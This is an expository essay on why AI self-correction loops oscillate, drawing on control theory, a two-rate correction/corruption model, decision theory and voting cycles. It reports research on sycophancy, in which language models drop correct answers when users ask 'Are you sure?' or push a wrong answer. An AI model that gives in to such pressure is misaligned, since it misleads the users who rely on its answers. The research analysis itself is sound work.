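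The guarantee fails for demands that aren't convex. Suppose a printer can fit a text on one card if it has at most 100 words, or on two cards if it has exactly 200, and the client wants at least 130. A 200-word text would satisfy both. But if the text has 100 words, the smallest change that satisfies the client is to lengthen it to 130, and the smallest change that then satisfies the printer is to cut it back to 100. The loop cycles because each correction is too small to reach the solution. Many demands on text are all-or-nothing in this way, such as the demand that a letter mention a deadline.

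With three or more demands, even very small corrections may not lead to a stable compromise. Censor, Eggermont and Gordon showed in 1983 that, for systems of linear equations with no solution, lowering the gain makes each correction smaller and shrinks the cycle towards a point with the smallest total of squared violations. De Pierro conjectured in 2001 that the same holds for all convex demands. Cominetti and colleagues disproved this with three convex shapes in three-dimensional space, where every point on a vertical line segment is an equally good compromise. The loop reaches a single cycle for any fixed gain, but as the gain shrinks, that cycle keeps moving up and down the segment without settling at one point.

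### What memory means to a control engineer

The forgetting view treats memory as a list of drafts and objections. In the most common kind of industrial controller, memory is a single number, the running total of past errors. Engineers call this design PID control, after the initials of the three terms it adds together. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the running total, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing, which serves as a forecast. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey in which 97 per cent of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills used PID control.

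The integral term exists to remove an error that never goes away. Suppose that the reviser adds 10 words of padding in every round, whatever else it does. With a gain of 0.5, the draft settles when the cut balances the padding:

$$0.5\,e = 10, \qquad e = 20$$

The loop has reached a fixed point with the letter still 20 words too long. If the reviser also cuts a tenth of the running total of past errors, the total and the cuts keep growing as long as the letter is too long. A draft that starts 40 words over comes within one word of the target after seven rounds, and in the long run the error disappears.

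This kind of memory removes a lasting error, but it doesn't generally stop swings and can cause them. If the reviser in this example cut three times the running total instead of a tenth, the length would swing forever. Åström and Murray note the same trade-off in machines, where more integral action removes the error faster but makes the system more prone to oscillate. The derivative term does damp swings, because it weakens the correction when the error is already shrinking quickly. But it also amplifies measurement noise, so it is risky in a loop with an erratic critic.

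*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies all three terms inside a language model. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity as it processes text. The paper shows that popular steering methods use only a proportional term, which leaves a lasting error. It adds the other two terms to remove that error and reduce overshoot. The running total builds up across the model's layers, so it isn't a memory of earlier drafts.

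Another standard device is a dead band, a range of small errors that the controller ignores. Suppose a letter should have 100 words, and the reviser can only add or remove whole sentences of 15 words. At 107 words it removes a sentence, which leaves 92, and then it adds one, which brings the letter back to 107. Near the target, the smallest change it can make is about twice the change it needs, so its gain is about 2. If the critic ignored errors of up to 8 words, the loop would stop immediately. A dead band would also have prevented the rewrite of the "perfect" answer in the shoplifting example, where the model corrected an error of zero and the gain was therefore infinite. But a dead band can't reconcile demands for at most 100 and at least 150 words unless it ignores errors of at least 25 words on each side, which amounts to changing the demands.

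Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, used similar ideas to decide when a model should rewrite its own instructions. In one task, the model had to label numbers red or blue by a hidden rule based on whether they were odd or even. The rule reversed three times in 120 steps, and 10 per cent of the feedback was wrong. Allowing a rewrite after each reported error gave 90.2 per cent accuracy with about 20 calls to the model that edits the instructions. Waiting until a decaying total of errors crossed a threshold gave 89.7 per cent with about half as many calls. In the tasks with numerical errors, a threshold on the current error worked like a dead band. These rules control only how often the model edits, and Xu leaves limits on the size of each edit to future work.

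### CyberCorrect

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a full correction loop in the language of control theory. The system under control is the model that writes the answers, and the target is an error-free answer, although the loop has no access to one. The sensor is a detector that estimates the type, severity and location of the worst error. The controller turns this diagnosis into a repair instruction, such as a request to redo the calculation in step 3.

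The detector scores the severity of an error from 0 to 1 using a weighted sum of three signals: how far five sampled solutions agree, how confident the model rates itself in each step, and whether each step follows from the one before. Below 0.3 the detector reports no error, which creates a dead band. Between 0.3 and 0.7 the controller prompts the model to make minimal edits, and above 0.7 it prompts the model to regenerate everything from the faulty step onwards.

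The loop stops if the severity changes by less than 0.05 from one round to the next, or after three revisions. If severity rises by more than 0.1, the loop rolls back to the previous answer. It also watches for oscillation, using the test

$$\text{ans}(y_t) = \text{ans}(y_{t-2}) \neq \text{ans}(y_{t-1})$$

where $\text{ans}$ picks out the final answer. If an answer returns in this way, the loop stops and gives the stored version with the lowest severity.

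Wu, Liu and Shu tested the system with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning problems, 110 each in mathematics, logic, common sense and multi-step reasoning. GPT-4 also generated the problems, and two people checked them. Of the 440, 360 contained a planted error and 80 were clean. The comparison included Self-Refine, Reflexion, which stores written notes on past failures, and Chain-of-Verification, which breaks claims into questions and checks them separately. The researchers also removed parts of CyberCorrect one at a time. All figures are percentages of the problems:

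| Method | Final accuracy | Overshoot | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reconsider | 61.2 | 22.7 | 14.5 |
| Self-Refine | 70.3 | 18.3 | 11.2 |
| Reflexion | 71.9 | 16.1 | 9.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 73.6 | 13.9 | 8.4 |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Without the error detector | 72.4 | 19.3 | 12.1 |
| Without the rules for stopping | 76.7 | 17.5 | 10.3 |
| With generic repair instructions | 74.2 | 14.8 | 8.7 |
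| Without the confidence ratings | 76.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Without rollback | 77.1 | 15.6 | 4.2 |

Self-Refine and Reflexion normally keep records of earlier attempts, but earlier answers still came back in about a tenth of the problems in this test. If the versions tested also kept records, the figures suggest that forgetting is not the whole explanation.

The experiments show much less about over-correction. CyberCorrect counts an overshoot whenever the severity score rises by more than 0.1, meaning only that the answer seems to have got worse. In control theory, an overshoot goes past the target. An answer can get worse because the reviser changed too much or because the critic flagged something that was right. The choice between minimal edits and full regeneration is the system's closest equivalent to a gain, and none of the experiments varies it separately. Removing the detector raised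 oscillation the most, from 3.6 to 12.1 per cent, so the quality of the critique seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the correction.

The measured oscillation rates also have limits. Three revisions produce four answers, which leaves only two chances to detect a return to an earlier answer, and the test misses a sequence such as A, B, C, A. If a question has only two possible answers, any two changes in a row count as an oscillation. A loop that stops after one revision can't oscillate by this definition. CyberCorrect stopped after 2.1 rounds on average, so some of its advantage may come from having fewer chances to oscillate.

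A wider dead band could in principle reduce swinging, but the published tests of it report only accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 79.8 per cent with a threshold of 0.3, and fell to 77.5 per cent at 0.2 and 75.9 per cent at 0.5. A low threshold triggers unnecessary corrections, and a high one lets real errors through.

Rollback works differently from windup protection in PID controllers, although Wu, Liu and Shu call it "directly analogous". Windup is a fault of the integral term, which depends on a running total of past errors. Åström and Murray illustrate it with a car on cruise control that meets a very steep hill. The car is too slow even with the throttle fully open, so the total keeps growing. When the car gets back to the right speed, the total is so large that the controller holds the throttle open and the car speeds past its target. Windup protection stops the total from growing while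 the throttle is at its limit. CyberCorrect has no running total, since each repair instruction depends only on the latest diagnosis. Rollback also restores an earlier output, whereas windup protection changes only the controller's memory. Xu, who also uses rollback, presents it as the derivative term.

A loop that keeps its history could have a problem closer to windup. Suppose a person asks ten times for a shorter contract, but the model can't shorten it because the law requires one of its clauses. If that clause later becomes unnecessary, a model that reads all ten complaints might cut far more than the clause.

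Rollback roughly halved the overshoot rate, from 15.6 to 8.2 per cent, but hardly affected oscillation. The oscillation rates, 4.2 and 3.6 per cent, differ by about three problems out of 440. The published algorithm may partly explain this. When it rolls back, it restores the earlier answer and its severity score but keeps the error type and location from the discarded answer. The next repair instruction can therefore describe a fault that the restored answer doesn't have.

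Wu, Liu and Shu say they use control theory as a design vocabulary and don't prove that the loop is stable. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) does give a condition under which a PID controller won't oscillate. Its controller raises or lowers the pressure on models to challenge an argument, based on a score for the quality of the reasoning. The condition limits the combined gains of the three terms and counts the integral gain once for every round allowed, so the maximum integral gain is smaller for longer runs. But the condition guarantees only that the pressure setting won't oscillate, and the answers could still swing back and forth.

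Nosrati and colleagues describe training from human feedback as a control loop, in which people's judgements are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys language models that help run physical systems such as power grids and robots. It treats a model's slowness as a delay and its false statements as disturbances of limited size. It identifies the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the central open problem.

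### Whether text has an error to measure

This mathematics requires a target and a distance from it, and most requests about writing specify neither. If a person asks for a warmer letter, nobody can measure how much warmth it lacks, so nobody can calculate whether the reviser's gain was 0.5 or 2. Different measures of distance also give different results, because a small change in wording can be a large change in meaning.

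Researchers can measure how much a text changes without knowing what the final text should be. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) tracks the similarity in meaning between successive outputs. When a model repeatedly paraphrased a text, the versions grew more alike, but when the same model repeatedly negated it, they formed no stable pattern. So whether a loop settles depends partly on the instruction, and a model has no single gain that applies to every task. In Wu and colleagues' abstract-polishing experiment, the edits shrank roughly exponentially, as they would in a loop with a constant gain below 1. But edits shrink in the same way as a loop approaches any fixed point, including a text that nobody wants.

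The objection is weaker where a program can check the output. Word counts, failed tests and numerical answers provide an error with a size and sometimes a direction. Jiang and colleagues have measured how models respond to exact feedback on length. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes* (2024), a survey, concludes that self-correction works well in tasks with reliable external feedback, and these are largely the tasks that provide this kind of error signal.

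Even then, the loop corrects only the error that the checker measures. *GraphInstruct* (2026) had GPT-4o mini generate networks of points and links to match a written specification, with detailed feedback from a program and up to 20 rounds of revision. Revision stopped helping after about five rounds. One measure, which compared the networks with real examples from fields such as chemistry, stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 however long the loop ran. The networks already passed the checker, so the loop had no measured error left to correct.

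## The view that the critic is at fault

A critic that finds fault with a right answer may lead the reviser to replace it with a wrong one, and a later critique may bring the right one back. On this view, loops oscillate because the critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a memory would only preserve its mistakes.

### Self-correction without outside help

The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers without outside information. GPT-4 correctly answered 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K collection at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8 per cent to 38.1 per cent after one round. The researchers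 concluded that language models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

Huang and colleagues found flaws in how some earlier papers had measured the large gains they reported. Some loops had used the known solutions to decide when to stop, so they never revised a right answer. With the same help, GPT-4's score rose from 191 to 195. In one of the writing tasks used to test Self-Refine, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

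*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes* reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. Self-correction did work on tasks that suited it unusually well, such as those whose answers can be split into parts, and in models that had gone through large-scale extra training.

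### The two-rate model

We can't tell how many answers GPT-4 changed from its fall from 191 correct answers to 183. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that only 9 answers were wrong to begin with. GPT-4 could have corrected none of them and made 8 right ones wrong, or corrected all 9 and made 17 right ones wrong.

Two rates separate these cases. The correction rate, $c$, is the share of wrong answers that one round makes right, and the corruption rate, $g$, is the share of right answers that one round makes wrong. If $p_t$ is the share of answers that are right after $t$ rounds, then

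$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-g) + (1-p_t)\,c$$

Another round raises accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

$$(1-p_t)\,c > p_t\,g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{c}{g} > \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The right-hand side is 3 when accuracy is 75 per cent and 19 when it is 95 per cent, so the same critic can help a less accurate model and harm a more accurate one. At 95 per cent, a loop that makes more than about 5 per cent of the right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer.

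To find where accuracy ends up, set $p_{t+1} = p_t = p^*$. This gives

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}, \qquad p_{t+1} - p^* = (1-c-g)(p_t - p^*)$$

The second equation has the same form as the rule for over-correction, with $c+g$ in place of the gain, so accuracy overshoots $p^*$ only if $c+g$ is above 1. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the end point.

Suppose that $c = 0.4$ and $g = 0.1$. Accuracy then settles at 80 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, it rises to 65, 72.5 and 76.25 per cent in the first three rounds. At 80 per cent, each round spoils a tenth of the right answers and corrects four tenths of the wrong ones, and both amount to 8 per cent of all answers. Accuracy stays the same, but 16 per cent of the answers change between right and wrong in every round. Each answer keeps alternating, staying right for 10 rounds on average and then wrong for 2.5.

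Accuracy would also stay at 80 per cent if four fifths of the answers were always right and the rest always wrong. While accuracy holds at 80 per cent, anywhere from none to 40 per cent of the answers could be changing each round, so a curve that levels off is no evidence that the loop has settled.

### What the rates are in practice

The rates in this example are realistic. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. With Chain-of-Verification, the model corrected 40.8 per cent of wrong answers and made 7.5 per cent of right ones wrong.

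Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for 11 models by asking each question a second time. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models review and revise their answers once. The first four results in the table are from Yang and colleagues, and the last two are from Stav and colleagues. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems, and SAT is the general form of the 2-SAT problem, with demands that can involve more than two features. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

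| Model and task | Right at first | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Answers that changed between right and wrong | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 19 | 84 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 5 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, BoolQ | 68.5 | 58.8 | 24.3 | 35 | 71 |
| DeepSeek 7B, BoolQ | 57.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 26 | 34 |
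| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 49.7 | 6.1 | 35 | 89 |

Average accuracy can barely change even when many individual answers do. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems went from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent, although about a quarter of its answers had gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. DeepSeek 7B's accuracy on BoolQ was about as steady, but nearly all of its answers stayed the same.

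If the critic is at fault, loops should do better where answers are easy to check, and Stav and colleagues found that they do. SAT problems are hard to solve, but checking a proposed solution only means going through the list of constraints. On these problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a right answer to a wrong one, and accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent. Across BBEH's problem types, revision helped more where two other models had rated the answers as easier to check.

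Prompts that improve one rate tend to worsen the other. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors in its GSM8K answers, the correction rate rose from 44.9 to 47.9 per cent and the corruption rate from 8.3 to 22.3 per cent. By the formula, that lowers long-run accuracy from 84 to 68 per cent. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both rates.

In a follow-up, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the model over several rounds of a memoryless loop. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict the results of five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across the models and tasks they tried. Llama 3 8B ended up at the same accuracy whether its starting answers were all wrong, all right or a mix, so a loop that starts with only right answers can change some of them to wrong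 ones.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, used the same two rates to study seven models on arithmetic, harder mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. An early version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines the loop in the same memoryless way. Only three of the seven models did not lose accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. All three had corruption rates below 0.5 per cent. GPT-5 was among the four that got worse. The strict limit follows from the break-even rule, since at 95 per cent accuracy even a corruption rate of 0.5 per cent cancels out a correction rate of 9.5 per cent.

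Liu and Meng then tried a prompt that asks the model to verify its answer first. It cut GPT-4o mini's corruption rate from 2 per cent to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 percentage points into a gain of 0.2. The prompt made almost no difference to models that already corrupted very few answers. This is good evidence that false alarms cause the losses, but the tiny gain shows the prompt's limits. A critic that approves every answer also has a corruption rate of zero but never improves anything. Liu and Meng conclude that real gains need a higher correction rate, which probably takes training.

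These rates depend partly on what a model is shown. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to solve 500 arithmetic problems again after giving it worked solutions by Mistral, which is weaker at these problems. Accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent, because Llama 3.2 corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114. When Mistral received Llama 3.2's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent. In another experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and broke 28 of them. When it also received material written by Mistral, it broke 100. Input from an unreliable outside source can therefore do more harm than letting a model revise its work alone.

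The two-rate model also assumes that only the current answer's correctness matters, not how the loop reached it. Reitich tested this assumption on a sequence of steps performed by different models. Predictions based on the separate steps were mostly close to the combined result, but they were off by 13 percentage points in one group of problems.

### "Are you sure?"

Some of the clearest evidence of flipping comes from challenges that contain no criticism. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer is a critic who challenges right and wrong answers alike.

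*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) isolates the effect by replaying the same answer word for word, with and without a challenge. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through a 54-step calculation and correctly judged which side of a threshold the result fell on. It kept this answer when nobody objected. When the user disagreed in a fairly confident tone, the model said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a wrong value on the other side of the threshold.

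In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and followed each answer with a request to reconsider it. After one request, OpenAI's o1-preview changed 13.2 per cent of its right answers, DeepSeek R1 7.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 58.8 per cent. In ten-round conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3 per cent of the questions. Because there are only two possible answers, every change after the first returns to an answer the model had already dropped.

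That is more flipping than the two-rate model predicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results after one request imply a correction rate of about 52 per cent and a corruption rate of 34 per cent, which would produce about four changes in ten rounds. If the later requests were like the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo must have become more likely to change its answer during the conversation. The earlier turns were still in its context, so forgetting can't be the reason.

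Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly Llama 3 8B favoured the right answer at each stage of its internal processing. The pattern after "Are you sure?" closely resembled the one after "You are wrong", so the model may treat a neutral question as a denial.

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, vary a lot in how often they flip when challenged. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, took questions that nine such models had answered correctly and challenged each answer eight times, in random order, with challenges that included "Are you sure?", insults, appeals to expertise and suggestions of a particular wrong answer. Claude 4.5 changed between right and wrong at least three times on 140 of 664 questions, or 21 per cent. DeepSeek R1 did so on 94 of 643 and GPT-5.1 on only 8 of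 578. So repeated flipping isn't inevitable, even under pressure designed to cause it. Suggesting a wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, so some of the flips reflect persuasion by a bad critic and not just doubt.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-rate model to conversations that repeated the same challenge nine times in a row. When the challenge was "You are wrong", Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions fell from about 41 per cent to a low of 29 per cent. In a control that repeated the question without any challenge, accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 percentage points.

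On a much harder set of questions, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points from roughly 10 per cent. He and colleagues suspect that random switching explains this, and the formula shows how it could. A model that picks at random among five options in every round has a correction rate of 20 per cent and a corruption rate of 80 per cent. Its accuracy settles at 20 per cent, so if it starts at 10 per cent, it will appear to be learning from its mistakes.

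Pressure can make a loop's answers worse without making them oscillate. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual answers, finds that empty challenges turn right answers wrong, but that neither challenging a wrong answer nor asking again corrects it. With a correction rate near zero, a right answer that turns wrong stays wrong.

### Whether memory would preserve the mistakes

A critic that makes the same mistake every time it sees the same draft can make a loop settle on a wrong answer. A loop usually flips endlessly only if the critic's verdicts on the same draft vary, although a critic with circular preferences (B over A, C over B, and A over C) can also keep it from settling.

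If the critic's verdicts vary, a loop that treats each one as final can permanently lose a right answer, such as the email the critic wrongly rejected once. A loop can instead use its record as evidence. In the two-rate model, a question with its own rates $c_i$ and $g_i$ has a right answer in a share $c_i/(c_i+g_i)$ of rounds. If $c_i$ is larger than $g_i$, this share is more than half, so a majority vote over enough rounds will pick the right answer even though the loop itself never settles.

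Huang and colleagues found that voting works well with independent answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 got 76.7 per cent right with one answer per problem and 88.2 per cent when nine answers were kept and put to a vote. When three copies of the model instead criticised one another's answers for two rounds, which also took nine answers, they got 83.0 per cent. Voting only works when answers can match exactly, though, so it is little use for choosing between drafts of a letter.

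### When the critic is right

The main problem with this view is that loops also fail when the critic makes no mistakes. In the email example, every objection was true, but the loop still cycled because the reviser repeatedly made the wrong edit in response to one of them. Jiang and colleagues found that models can get stuck even when a program lists every fault in the draft.

Knowing that an answer is wrong often isn't enough to put it right. Huang and colleagues used the known solutions to protect GPT-4's right answers, and the model had up to two tries at each of the nine it had got wrong. Reitich notes that it corrected four of them, since its total rose from 191 to 195. That feedback showed only that an answer was wrong, but more detailed feedback doesn't solve the problem either. *CCTU* (2026) tests how well models use software tools under complicated rules, and gives them detailed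 feedback when they break one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 per cent of its errors, the most of any model, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 per cent. Extended reasoning helped some models and made others worse, which the paper attributes to models persisting more firmly with a bad approach.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates three abilities that the critic view tends to treat as one: noticing an error, finding where it is, and correcting it. A model that is good at noticing errors isn't always good at correcting them. The Claude model in the study noticed only 10 per cent of its errors, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-3.5, yet both corrected a larger share of their errors than a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder to correct.

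If a loop revises only rejected answers and its critic never rejects a right one, the corruption rate is zero. The loop keeps a right answer once it reaches one, so answers stop flipping between right and wrong. But the loop can still move from one wrong answer to another for as long as it runs, and in that case the reviser is at fault.

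## The view that what people want does not single out one output

Forgetting, over-correction and false alarms can all make a loop miss its target. A loop may also oscillate because it has no single target. A person may find two drafts equally acceptable, the members of a group may want different things, or someone may work out what they want only by reading drafts.

### Two acceptable letters

Suppose someone needs a letter of condolence. Draft A is short and plain, and draft B is longer and recalls a holiday with the person who died. The sender would post either letter and has no preference between them.

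The sender may think the drafts are equally good, which decision theorists call indifference, or may be unable to rank them, which is called a preferential gap. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tells the two apart with the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if it gains a dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Likewise, if fixing a clumsy phrase in draft A doesn't make the sender prefer A to draft B, the sender has a preferential gap.

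Preferences with gaps are called incomplete. Standard decision theory treats them as irrational, but Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that the theory should change because such preferences are very common in ordinary life.

No single score can represent incomplete preferences like these. Let $A^+$ be draft A with the clumsy phrase fixed, and suppose that equal scores mean "no preference". Then

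$$u(A) = u(B), \qquad u(B) = u(A^+), \qquad \text{so} \quad u(A) = u(A^+)$$

But the sender prefers $A^+$ to A, so the scores can't be equal. The equations for over-correction require a numerical error that a loop can reduce to zero, and there is none here.

### How harmless swaps add up to a loss

Suppose the sender accepts any new draft that isn't worse than the current one. The sender starts with draft A and accepts B, then accepts $A^-$, a slightly worse version of A, because the small change isn't enough to make it worse than B. Each swap follows the rule, but the sender ends up with a worse letter than the original. Thornley credits this kind of example to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

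The losses can accumulate. Score each draft out of 10 for brevity and for warmth, and suppose that the sender prefers one draft to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The loop can then go through these drafts, with brevity first:

$$(9,4),\ (4,9),\ (8,4),\ (4,8),\ (7,4),\ (4,7),\ (6,4),\ (4,6),\ (5,4),\ (4,5)$$

The sender never accepts a draft worse than the one before it, but the last draft is no shorter than the second and much less warm.

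Thornley proposes preventing this with a rule against choosing any option that you like less than one you turned down earlier. The rule blocks the swap from (4,9) to (8,4), because the sender has already turned down (9,4), which is better than (8,4).

This rule requires memory. When the sender compares (4,9) with (8,4), neither draft contains any trace of (9,4), so a loop without memory can't detect the loss. The loop can still discard any rejected draft that is worse than another rejected draft, because anything worse than the discarded draft is also worse than the one it keeps.

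In a loop where the sender can always keep the current draft, the rule never blocks an improvement. Suppose the current draft isn't worse than anything the sender has turned down, and a better draft arrives. If some rejected draft were better than the new one, it would also be better than the current one, which contradicts the assumption. The rule therefore blocks only swaps between drafts that the sender doesn't rank, and refusing such a swap doesn't go against any preference. Thornley's proof covers more general sequences of choices, in which the agent may not be able to keep its current option. It assumes that the agent knows in advance what it will be offered and can plan backwards from the end.

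However, the rule still allows the loop to oscillate in the sequence A, B, A, B, because neither draft is worse than the other. It prevents the drafts from getting worse, but the loop needs another rule to stay with one of them.

Under a stricter rule that needs no memory, the sender accepts a new draft only when it is better than the current one. The loop then can't swing between A and B or slide down to $A^-$. But a reviser usually works on the current draft, so it may have to pass through B to reach something better than A. For example, it might add the holiday story and then cut everything but its best line, producing a short letter that improves on A. If the sender refuses B, the reviser never gets to make that cut.

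### What critics say of the rule

Thornley's proposal is part of a debate about whether capable AI systems will end up with complete preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences choose strategies that leave them worse off than necessary. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems against that claim.

Their argument can be illustrated with two siblings who write the condolence letter together and must both agree to every change. From best to worst, one ranks the drafts A, $A^-$, B, and the other ranks them B, A, $A^-$. Both prefer A to $A^-$, but they cannot move from $A^-$ to A if the only way is through B, because the first sibling vetoes the move from $A^-$ to B and the second vetoes the move from B to A.

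The siblings could make a deal before they start. Each agrees to give up one veto with a certain probability, and they choose the probabilities so that they get B as often as before, but A more often and $A^-$ less often. Both siblings gain. Once they have drawn lots to decide which vetoes to give up, they may have a complete joint ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them.

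The reply is that this argument depends on the veto rule, which considers one swap at a time. An agent that plans a whole sequence of swaps can accept B on the way to A, and it can refuse $A^-$ if it has already turned down A. It doesn't have to rank A against B to do either.

Another criticism is that rules like Thornley's gradually remove the gaps in practice. Every refusal limits what the agent may choose later, so it may eventually behave as though its preferences were complete. Participants in the debate call this "trammelling". A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that its approach just moves all of the trammelling to the start. Trammelling matters because one of Thornley's proposals relies on preferential gaps to make AI systems willing to shut down. For someone writing a letter, though, narrowing the choices is useful because the aim is to finish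 with one draft.

### Three reviewers and no winning draft

Groups can fail to single out an output even if every member has a complete ranking. Suppose three reviewers rank three drafts of a press release as follows:

| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer draft A to draft B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. If the loop starts with A and adopts any draft that a majority prefers, it can go from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. This can happen even though nobody changes their mind and every objection is sincere. If three reviewers each ranked three drafts at random, they would produce a cycle like this in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6 per cent.

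The group has no best draft, so even a full record can't reveal one. If the reviewers refuse to return to a draft they have voted out, the loop ends, but the result depends on where it began. Starting from A, it ends with B, although two of the three reviewers prefer A to B. Thornley's rule doesn't help either, because it assumes that preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and the majority's preferences are not. After the group moves from A to C, the rule forbids a move to B because a majority prefers A to B, even though a majority also prefers B to C.

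The group could require unanimity instead. This prevents the cycle but leaves gaps in the group's ranking. Every switch from one of drafts A, B and C to another has at least one opponent, so the group keeps whichever draft it starts with.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority cycles can extend much further when drafts differ by degree. His theorem treats each option as a point in a space with two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. Unless the ideals balance in a particular way, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. With three voters and two dimensions, they balance only if all three ideals lie on a straight line.

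For example, suppose that the reviewers measure detail and formality relative to their organisation's usual style. Ana's ideal is (0, 0), Ben's is (10, 0) and Chloe's is (0, 10). The table shows how far each draft is from each reviewer's ideal:

| Draft | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who prefers it to the draft before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 | Starting draft |
| (7, 7) | 9.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Ben and Chloe |
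| (−6, 7) | 9.2 | 17.5 | 6.7 | Ana and Chloe |
| (3, 15) | 15.3 | 16.6 | 5.8 | Ben and Chloe |
| (3, −14) | 14.3 | 15.7 | 24.2 | Ana and Ben |

After four majority votes, the group has a draft that all three reviewers like much less than the one they started with. They would vote unanimously to return to the starting draft, and then the same series of votes could begin again.

The theorem shows where votes can lead, but not how likely they are to lead there. Someone has to propose these drafts in this order, and a reviser that suggests only modest compromises may never do so. A loop can also behave like a divided group without holding any votes, as when Constitutional AI draws a different principle for each round.

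### Cycles in the preferences of model judges

A critic that compares drafts can have circular preferences of its own. AI developers often ask a language model to judge which of two outputs is better, and researchers have measured how often such judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) defines the rate for one document as the share of possible triples of outputs that form such a cycle. If the judge picked winners by tossing a coin, a quarter of the triples would be cycles.

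In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' answers. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour an answer for its position. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4.0 per cent of cases when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and in 8.5 per cent when they were close. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was between 21 and 23 per cent whichever chatbots it compared, close to the rate random choices would produce. Averaged over all the instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on 20 chatbots contained no cycles, so a judge can rank chatbots consistently even when its preferences among individual answers form cycles.

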